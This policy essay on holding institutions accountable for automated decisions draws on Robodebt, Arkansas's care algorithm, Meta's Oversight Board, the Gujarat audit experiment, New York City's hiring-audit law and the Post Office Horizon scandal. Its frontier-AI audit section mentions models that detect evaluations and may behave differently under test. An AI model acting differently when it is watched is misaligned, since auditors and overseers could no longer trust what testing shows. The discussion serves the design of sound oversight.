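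In 2018, the social services department dropped an appeal against another adverse ruling. According to earlier legal advice on that case, an appeal would make the question of legality public.

Inattention probably explains some of this. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read Carney's decision. The manager told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 a year per person. The staff had other work, but a few of them could surely have read the decisions about the department's most controversial program.

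The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might have stopped the program in 2017, but concluded that it complied with the law after a senior official intentionally misled the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this official and one other engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

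Two lawsuits finally forced the department to address averaging. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court, where a ruling would have been public and hard to ignore. The department recalculated the debt within days and later dropped it. By late March, government lawyers had advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and the department looked for a way to end the case without a ruling on averaging, which was almost exactly the strategy Galanter described.

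It failed because Masterton's lawyers, at the publicly funded Victoria Legal Aid, had other clients. One of them, Deanna Amato, filed a second case in June. The government could settle with each client but not with everyone the lawyers might represent next, which in effect made the legal aid service a repeat player too.

The first lawsuit also led the department to seek the opinion of the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, though the department took five months to send the question. On September 24, 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law. On November 19, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Eight days later, the government consented to court orders declaring that Amato's debt had no lawful basis. The program closed on June 30, 2020, without a judge having decided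 in a contested hearing whether averaging was lawful.

By then, according to The New Daily, the government had wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had killed themselves while it pursued them for false debts. It later repaid the money and cancelled the remaining averaged debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

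The tribunal could obtain the facts and rule against the department, so it did well on the first two of the three questions we ask of any channel. It failed on the third because, for more than two years, the department lost almost nothing by ignoring the tribunal.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. According to Pi and colleagues, nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. State officials pointed to others whose hours had gone up and said the algorithm was "much more objective" than human assessors, who might play favorites.

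When people sued, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and granted back pay, but it resisted an audit and kept using the algorithm. A plaintiff could therefore get their care back while a neighbor with the same condition and the same assessment answers went without.

An audit would have been useful. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) that the litigation had exposed a mistake in the way the software handled cerebral palsy, and that the mistake gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. Making an exception for one person with cerebral palsy doesn't require anyone to find that mistake, and it may satisfy the person with the best reason to look for it.

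Arkansas eventually abandoned the algorithm after further lawsuits and public outcry. Pi and colleagues warn that abandoned systems can reappear in a similar form, so a court order should prohibit the faulty practice as well as the particular software.

### What an institution saves by losing

The insurer in the earlier example wrongly denied 12,000 requests and lost 800 appeals. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that each wrong denial saved it $500. Repaying the 800 winners costs

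$$800 \times \$500 = \$400{,}000$$

and leaves the insurer with $5.6 million that it owes to the other 11,200 people. If correcting the model would cost $1 million, an insurer that thought only about money would leave it alone.

Now suppose that one faulty rule caused 9,000 of the wrong denials, including 600 that were successfully appealed, and that a single ruling against the rule reopens all 9,000.

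| What a successful appeal leads to | People repaid | Insurer repays | Insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the winner only | 800 | $0.4 million | $5.6 million |
| Payment to everyone the same rule affected | 9,200 | $4.6 million | $1.4 million |

The insurer no longer profits from the faulty rule once somebody has won a ruling against it. But the first such ruling now costs $4.5 million instead of $500, so the insurer has a much stronger reason to prevent it. It could offer the first appellant $5,000 to withdraw and sign a confidentiality agreement, and most people who were owed $500 would gladly accept. Settlements and voluntary reversals therefore have to trigger reopening too, or the insurer will mostly pay generous settlements to avoid it.

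Repayment alone also leaves the insurer ahead if it might never get caught. Let $p$ be the chance that anybody exposes the rule and $m$ the multiple of the original amount that the insurer then has to pay. On average, breaking the rule stops being profitable only when

$$p \times m \geq 1$$

If the chance is one in two, the insurer would have to pay double. A regulator could collect the extra as a fine, and the people affected would receive what they were owed plus interest.

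Robodebt's figures are just as lopsided. The average person lost about A$2,000. If the 431 debts that failed at the tribunal were of average size, giving them up would have cost under A$900,000, or roughly a tenth of one percent of what the government took. Ignoring the tribunal was very expensive in the end, but taxpayers paid for it, years later. Officials aren't insurers, though, and those who ran Robodebt seem to have worried more about promised budget savings and embarrassment than about any calculation like this one.

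### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and relies heavily on automated systems to remove posts. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is probably the best-known attempt by a technology company to connect individual appeals to wider policy. Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on whether a post should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies and systems. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but can refuse them.

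Meta funds the Board through a trust. It gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, which protects the Board in the short run, but it can decide whether to give more.

One of the Board's first cases began in October 2020, when Instagram's software mistakenly removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, which the rules allowed for this purpose. After the Board took the case, Facebook (now Meta) restored the post and argued that nothing was left to decide. The Board refused to drop the case and recommended better detection of such images. The company later improved its software, which then sent human reviewers thousands of posts it might otherwise have removed. A body that can keep a case open after the company gives in can defeat the tactic that worked against Masterton.

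The Board had less success in a 2023 case from Cambodia. It ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations, and it reported that Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of them. For example, Meta now tells more users which rule they broke. Such changes help far more people than the Board could by ruling on individual cases. But the count gives a minor clarification the same weight as a major reform, and it partly depends on what Meta reports about its own work. Meta may also accept the least burdensome recommendations most readily.

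Critics, including a group that called itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board, have argued that Meta's Oversight Board gives the company the appearance of independent oversight while leaving Meta in control of what matters most. For example, the Board can't order changes to how Meta ranks posts. It also received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 but published only 12 decisions. It has since added a faster procedure for simple cases, but nearly everyone who appeals will still get no ruling. Under the Board's charter, Meta must consider whether it is technically and operationally feasible to apply a ruling to identical content it finds in parallel contexts, but Meta makes that judgment itself.

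On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech and rely less on automated removal for minor violations. These were probably Meta's largest changes to moderation since the Board began, and the Board had not reviewed them. The Board initially welcomed parts of the announcement, but in April it criticized Meta for acting hastily and for not saying whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess those effects now.

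People can reasonably disagree about whether the new rules were better. Meta cut back on automated removals, some of which had been wrong, as the Board had often complained. But a company that can rewrite its rules at will doesn't need to defy a ruling about them. The Board has achieved a fair amount by persuasion, but it has power only over individual posts, not over the system.

### Making one ruling count for everyone

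Publishing decisions is the cheapest reform. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier welfare decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or affect policy, and setting up a system in the department to bring important rulings to senior officials' attention. The Australian Government's *Government response* accepted these and the commission's other main recommendations, at least in principle. Somebody has to remove personal details before publication, and a rare illness or an unusual job can identify a person even without a name. Somebody other than the losing institution should choose which rulings are significant. Sorting them is easier than it was in 2017 because an AI model can group 13,000 decisions by issue within hours, so institutions can no longer use the excuse that nobody could read them all.

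Publication doesn't oblige the institution to do anything, though. A stronger rule would give it perhaps 60 days to choose between appealing an adverse ruling and applying it to everyone in the same position. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to defend Robodebt's use of averaging in public in 2017 or give it up, so the scheme couldn't have lasted nearly as long.

First-tier adjudicators make mistakes and contradict each other, so one eccentric ruling could rewrite a national program if an official missed the deadline to appeal. Appeals are also hard on claimants who have already won. The human services department gave this concern as a reason for not appealing, and although the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme treated that reason with some cynicism, the concern is fair. The institution could pay the claimant's legal costs and let them keep the money whatever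 the outcome, so that the appeal decides only the rule for everyone else. Australia's tribunal, which replaced an older one in 2024, has a panel for cases that raise important issues. Other members have to take the panel's guidance decisions into account, which should reduce the contradictions.

A weaker version would only require the institution to say whether it intends to follow a ruling, so that a lawyer or journalist could at least challenge an open refusal. The US tax agency already publishes such notices for some of the court cases it loses. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the US Social Security Administration sometimes applied appeals court rulings only to the people who had sued, and kept using the rejected standards for other disabled people in the same region.

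Reopening similar cases gets money to people who never appealed. This is often easier with automated decisions than with human ones, because the institution can search its records for every case where it applied the faulty rule. It should then pay people without making them apply, since most people who didn't appeal won't apply either. Deciding which cases are similar is the hard part. A division by 26 is easy to trace, but a machine learning model may have rejected two people for different combinations of reasons. In that case, the institution could run the corrected model on the old files and have people check those whose result changes. Reopening can't undo some losses. An employer that wrongly rejected 500 applicants for 20 jobs can't hire them all, and would have to offer compensation or a fresh chance at the next vacancy. Reopening should also only change results in people's favor,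 so that nobody loses a benefit because someone else won an appeal.

Some faults are too urgent to wait for a final ruling. A regulator could suspend automatic denials once a system's error rate passes a threshold. An error rate estimated by independently re-reviewing a random sample is a safer trigger than the overturn rate, which the institution can manipulate. In the earlier example, the review of 400 files put the error rate between 8% and 14%, so a 5% threshold would clearly have justified suspension.

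A suspension can hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it halts payments as well as denials. To avoid this, the system could keep approving people while humans decide the cases it would have refused. That would slow decisions and let some mistaken approvals through, which is tolerable for home care but might not be for a system that blocks stolen credit cards. A small sample will also sometimes produce a false alarm, so the regulator should suspend a system only when the whole range of likely error rates is above the threshold.

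Somebody then has to check that the institution has done what it promised. A court or regulator can set deadlines and appoint a monitor who reports publicly and can ask for penalties. Monitors are expensive and can end up just counting completed tasks, such as how many staff have attended a training course. A better test is to take 50 cases that the old system wrongly denied, change the names and a few irrelevant details, and put them through the new one. If it still denies 40 of them, the institution hasn't fixed the problem.

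## Who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

A simple way to audit a repaired system is to put disguised cases through it, but this works only if the institution can't influence the test. If the institution picks the 50 cases, or if the tester hopes to be hired again next year, a system that still wrongly denies people may pass.

An audit depends on who sets the standard, picks the auditor, pays, decides what the auditor may examine, and receives the report, and on whether the recipient has the power to act on it. An institution can make an audit harmless to itself without controlling all of this. If a lender writes the standard, even a scrupulous auditor may certify only that the lender has a fairness policy. The standard can also weaken while the certificate stays the same, as happened with fair trade coffee. If the lender controls the report, it can commission a thorough audit and withhold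 the results.

### What honesty costs an auditor

An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody discovers a false report, $F$ the penalty for it, and $V$ the value of keeping the client. An auditor that cares only about money stays honest when

$$p \times F > V$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that the client is worth $200,000 in future fees, and that a false report carries a 5% chance of a $500,000 penalty. The expected penalty is

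$$0.05 \times \$500{,}000 = \$25{,}000$$

so a false report gains the auditor eight times what it costs. To make honesty pay, the chance of detection would have to rise above 40%, or the penalty above $4 million.

Most auditors are less cynical than this, and a client won't always leave after a bad report. But even if it leaves only half the time, honesty costs the auditor $100,000 on average, still four times the expected penalty. A client that can shop around also needs to find only one dishonest auditor, even if most are honest.

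Random assignment lowers $V$, because if a regulator picks each year's auditor by lot, the client has no future fees to offer. The client could still offer a bribe, so suppose the most it can hide in its accounts is $60,000. Re-inspection raises $p$. Suppose the regulator has a second auditor repeat 20% of audits, and that a repeat always exposes a false report.

| Arrangement | What the auditor gains by lying | Expected penalty | Does honesty pay? |
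|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the auditor, 5% chance of detection | $200,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Re-inspection only | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Random assignment only | $60,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Both | $60,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; final version 1986), the economist Jean Tirole explained why secret payments do so much damage. In his model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor might be an engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's parts and reports how many are faulty. If the employer can see all payments between the engineer and the worker, it can get the truth cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. When the employer has no other evidence of quality, the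 engineer's reports become worthless, and the employer may as well not hire the engineer.

These secret rewards usually aren't cash. An AI company could offer an auditor a consulting contract, early access to its next model or a job. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which supports rotating auditors. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a deal made before the inspection, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to inspect.

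### The factories of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. The average audit price was about 24,000 rupees, but properly auditing a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

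In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

At the 233 factories, the research team assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

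Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of the factories, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit presumably attracted less attention than a very low one, and auditors could write it down without measuring anything. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

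The new system cut false readings of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for being slightly over a limit, but usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cut pollution when a truthful report would have put them at risk of these penalties. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the auditors might have become just as honest without reducing pollution much.

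The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have made deals with the colleges that checked them. Under both systems, roughly 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year.

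### Would it work for AI?

Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire when they assess chatbots. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but nobody has agreed on how to measure a chatbot's safety, so competent auditors can honestly disagree. If auditors earn more for matching a second auditor, one who finds a problem that nobody else thought to look for may lose money.

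A company can also change its model between the audit and the re-inspection, so it would have to keep a copy of the audited version and its records. It could also prepare for the visit. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters that day. An AI company can tune a model to do well on a known test, and the model may behave differently because it detects the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. Re-inspection should therefore include records of what the system did in real use, which are harder to stage.

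Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, but only a handful of organizations can test the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where start-up costs are high. That seems sensible for AI, although by Tirole's argument it also gives the auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

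These objections matter less for software that screens job applicants, because much of the audit is counting who applied and who got through. A second auditor with the same records should get the same totals.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits like this since July 2023, but lets employers pick and pay the auditor. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often people of different sexes and races get through, using

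$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

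For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell from this how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. It applies if the software's score counts for more than any other factor in the decision, if the employer relies on nothing else, or if the score can override a person's conclusion. An employer that weights the score at 30% and the interview at 31% can therefore argue that it needs no audit, while a competitor using the same software with the weights reversed would need one, and outsiders can't see the weights. Of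 the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which seems suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Even an honest auditor can do little about this. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more.

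Even published audits are hard to find and often incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found no central collection and spent hundreds of hours locating 116 audits. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could compare them. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose that in the earlier example another 30 applicants didn't state their sex and none of them advanced. If all 30 were women, the selection rate for women falls to 40 out of 130, or about 31%, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.62. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratios below 0.8, but that counting the applicants with missing data could often have pushed the ratios below that level.

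Employers mostly rent this software, and the law puts its duties on them rather than on the vendor, so the auditor may have no right to see the training data or the inner workings. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line, 75%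 never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints, and it may follow through. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a new commissioner with more money and staff. But complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law, since applicants often don't know that software ranked them.

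The city could borrow much of Gujarat's system. Every employer that uses hiring software, however much weight it gives the score, would register and pay a fee into a common fund. The city would assign auditors by lot, have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results from the raw records, and publish everything in one place. Small employers would object to the cost, with some reason, so the city could let those using the same product share an audit, provided the auditor still reported each employer's results separately.

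### The investigators the Post Office hired

Choosing an honest auditor isn't enough if the client can end the audit. Between 1999 and 2015, the UK's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers after Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing. Horizon was not AI, but the managers were in much the same position as someone contesting an AI decision, because they had to show that a computer was wrong while the institution accusing them held the records.

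In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office agreed to pay for an independent investigation. It hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, with the approval of the MPs and the branch managers' campaign group. This was a better start than most audits get, because the people affected had a say in choosing the auditor.

Second Sight said in its interim report in July 2013 that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon. It also reported two faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office stressed the first finding in public, although the second caused alarm in private. Within days, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had testified for it in criminal cases without disclosing faults the engineer knew about. The people convicted in Post Office prosecutions didn't learn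 of that advice until 2020.

The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, and Second Sight was to investigate the cases of the roughly 150 people who applied. It asked for the complete prosecution files, which would have shown what the Post Office knew when it accused people, but the Post Office refused to hand them all over. In February 2015, one of the investigators, Ian Henderson, told a parliamentary committee about the refusal. The next month, the Post Office closed the group overseeing the scheme and gave Second Sight notice. In April, the firm finished its last report, in which it criticized the Post Office for prosecuting people without properly investigating why the money appeared to be missing. The Post Office rejected the report's conclusions.

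Second Sight reported the problems even though it had a single large client and a strong financial reason to please it, so its report was harsher than the formula for an auditor's honesty would have predicted. The investigators deserve credit for that, but their report didn't protect the branch managers, because the Post Office could dismiss the firm with very few consequences at the time. 555 of the managers paid for a lawsuit with the help of a commercial funder, and in 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

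A few more terms in the original contract might have helped. It could have listed the records Second Sight would get and let a retired judge settle disputes about them within two weeks. It could also have allowed only that judge to dismiss the investigators, and required each report to go to the MPs and the Post Office on the same day. The Post Office might have refused these terms in 2012, but then the MPs would have known early on how much independence it would accept.

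### Audits of leading AI models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly choose their own examiners. They give early access to new models to selected outside groups, including the nonprofit METR, which tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior, and government institutes in the UK and the United States. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for this work, although it has accepted free use of their models. Public money funds the government institutes. Payment is therefore less of a problem here than in Gujarat, but a tester that annoys a developer could still lose access to its next model, which may matter more to the tester than a fee.

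METR was unusually open about its terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. In return, OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model, which gave METR more information than outside testers usually got. METR needed the answers to interpret its tests, but it largely had to take OpenAI's word for them. Readers also can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a damning report.

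In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Most of the large developers have signed a code of practice that gives them a recognized way to comply, though Meta refused. Signatories to the code's safety chapter have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluation, for which it can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to evaluate models matters even if it is seldom used, because a developer that picks a lenient evaluator has to allow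 for a second evaluation.

A 2024 California bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. Its replacement, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and say how far they used outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by saying it used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services but doesn't require an outside audit either. Both laws make it easier to catch a developer that breaks its published promises, but the developer still decides what to promise.

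Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote stronger audits. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making, as well as individual models. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and access, much as the best outside testers do now. At the highest, they have enough continuous access to detect a company actively trying to deceive them. Nobody can yet provide the highest level, and AVERI treats it as a goal.

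A scale like this would make a claim such as "independently audited" easier to judge, because a company would have to say which level it meant. AVERI doesn't plan to do the audits itself, and hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand them even where the law doesn't require them. They might, but an insurer cares about losses it would have to cover, so it has less reason to pay for an audit of harms to people who can't sue.

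### Secrecy and access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, since each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, are very valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, and a small auditing group may be easier to break into than the developer. A detailed report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon would also be dangerous to publish.

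As with trade secrets in an appeal, these are mostly reasons to control how an auditor works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its replies will miss faults that would show up in its internal workings, its training data or the developer's own records. The developer can let the auditor examine all of these on secure computers on its premises that prevent the weights from being exported. Many questions can be answered without the weights. To find out whether managers released a model after it failed a safety test, an auditor needs the test results, some emails and an hour to interview the people who ran the test.

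Confidentiality terms should be similarly narrow. The developer could ask the auditor to remove a dangerous detail or a genuine trade secret, and a regulator would settle disagreements, but the developer shouldn't be able to change the conclusion. The auditor should always be free to publish what it asked to see and what the developer refused to provide. "The company did not give us the results of two internal tests" reveals no secret, and readers can draw their own conclusions. Auditors make mistakes, so the developer should get perhaps two weeks to reply, and the auditor should publish the reply with the report.

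For leading models, a reasonable version of Gujarat's system would use a small pool of auditors that a regulator has checked for competence and security. The regulator would assign one to each developer at random for about three years, pay the auditor from a levy on all developers, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Only the regulator could dismiss an auditor. Audit staff would have to wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they had audited, which would make it harder to hire good people, because developers pay far better. Relying on a public regulator is also risky, since a new government can change an institute's purpose as well as its name.

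None of this would help the warehouse applicant in Denver much if the auditors looked only for catastrophic risks. A model that poses no such risk can still rank older applicants lower, depending on how an employer uses it. Applicants need an audit of the hiring system, and their appeals panel needs the right to read the full report. Applicants should also be able to trigger an audit, for instance when 50 people make the same complaint about the same software within a year. At present, an employer in New York City can know from its own audit that the software disadvantages a group, and a person from that group can still lose an appeal for lack of evidence.

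## How insiders object without being identified or punished

An employer's staff could often supply the evidence a rejected applicant lacks. They know what an unpublished audit found, which tests a system failed and what managers said before they approved it. Australian government lawyers doubted that Robodebt's income averaging was lawful before the program began, and a Fujitsu engineer knew about faults in Horizon while testifying for the Post Office. The people who were sent false debts or prosecuted had no way to find this out.

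A dissent channel can fail because someone punishes the person who speaks, which also discourages others from speaking. It can also fail because nobody acts on the report. This second failure is harder to notice, since the employee gets a polite acknowledgment and the company records the concern as handled.

### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two choices for unhappy members of an organization. They can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty delays their exit, which gives voice time to work. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but if leaving is very easy, the people who care most go first and managers no longer hear their complaints. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even after trucks began competing with it. Its most demanding customers switched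 to trucks instead of complaining, and the railway could afford to lose them because the government covered its losses.

If an AI company's most worried safety researchers resign, its next launch may face much less internal opposition. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* disputes the idea that power comes only from being able to leave easily, and argues that limits on exit can push people to organize and speak up. That could apply to employees who would lose a visa or valuable shares by resigning, though the risk of those losses also makes them easier to threaten.

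Hirschman also noticed that an organization can neutralize dissenters by giving them a role. During the Vietnam War, some officials who doubted the war became the Johnson administration's recognized dissenters. Their colleagues heard them out, felt better for it, and discounted their views because everyone knew in advance what they would say. A company can easily treat the one researcher who always raises safety concerns the same way.

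### What happens after a complaint

Much of the evidence on internal complaints concerns sexual harassment. Harassment is very different from a faulty model, but the complainant's position is similar. In both cases, a junior person accuses a senior one, and their employer decides what to do.

Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, followed 805 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They judged grievance procedures by the share of managers who were women. Harassment often makes women quit, so a procedure that reduced it should have been followed by more women in management. They couldn't use the number of complaints, because a good procedure may bring in more of them.

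Across all the workplaces, the only statistically clear change after a grievance procedure was introduced was a fall in the share of managers who were Asian-American women. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020) reports larger effects where the fewest managers were women. There, the procedures reduced the number of Black women managers by 14% over several years, and the numbers of Latina and Asian-American women managers by 10% each. These are relative changes, so a 14% decline would reduce Black women's share of management jobs from 2% to about 1.7%. The declines disappeared in the companies with the most women managers.

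Dobbin and Kalev think retaliation is the main reason. In one survey of federal workers they cite, two-thirds of the women who had reported a harasser were then assaulted, taunted, demoted or fired by the harasser or the harasser's friends. They also think women managers are more likely to believe a complaint, which would explain why the procedures did less damage where there were more of them.

This wasn't an experiment. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between workplaces and for trends in each state and industry, but a company may introduce a procedure because of a recent harassment scandal, and some women would then have left anyway. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* cites a more encouraging study, in which most US Postal Service employees were satisfied with its system, but concludes that investing more in such procedures probably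 wouldn't change discrimination much. Employers therefore can't assume that complaint procedures help, even though courts have often given employers credit for having one. The evidence also doesn't show that these procedures usually do harm.

Confidentiality rules can also undermine complaints. In a summary of this research, Dobbin and Kalev explain that these rules are supposed to protect both sides, but they often keep investigators from asking around to see whether there is a pattern. They can also hide the outcome from the person who complained, and some complainants quit because they think nothing happened when the employer had disciplined the harasser. A safety researcher who reports a hidden test result and hears nothing for four months may reach the same conclusion.

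One alternative is an ombuds office, which is outside the chain of command and hears complaints in confidence. MIT set one up in 1973, and by the early 1980s it was receiving about 500 complaints a year. According to Dobbin and Kalev, more than 90% of its visitors in the 1980s wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75% worried about reprisals if they complained formally. Harassed workers still seem to want something like this. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of people who had experienced harassment and recommended an independent body to which victims can report.

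An ombuds office suits someone who wants a colleague to stop doing something. It suits a safety concern less well, because an informal solution might be to move the worried researcher to another team and release the model anyway. The office can still help by counting complaints by department and telling the board when eight people have raised the same worry.

### Why anonymity may not be enough

Companies usually respond to the fear of retaliation by offering an anonymous hotline. This protects the caller if hundreds of people could have made the call. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) gives the example of two police officers on patrol. If one takes a bribe and an investigation begins, that officer knows the other reported it, even if the report was anonymous.

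One model has three parties: an employer, a manager who may misbehave, and a colleague who would know. The manager can't see the colleague's report but can see whether an investigation starts, and threatens to retaliate if it does. Suppose the employer investigates every complaint and never investigates without one. The threat then keeps the colleague quiet, so no investigation happens and the manager never has to retaliate.

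Now suppose the employer also investigates one manager in five at random. The manager will sometimes be investigated even though the colleague said nothing. The manager must then either punish a loyal colleague, which takes effort and may attract attention, or not carry out the threat. The colleague also has less reason to stay silent, because staying silent no longer guarantees protection from punishment.

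What matters for deniability is how much more often investigations follow a complaint than no complaint:

$$\text{information revealed by an investigation} = \frac{\Pr(\text{investigation} \mid \text{complaint})}{\Pr(\text{investigation} \mid \text{no complaint})}$$

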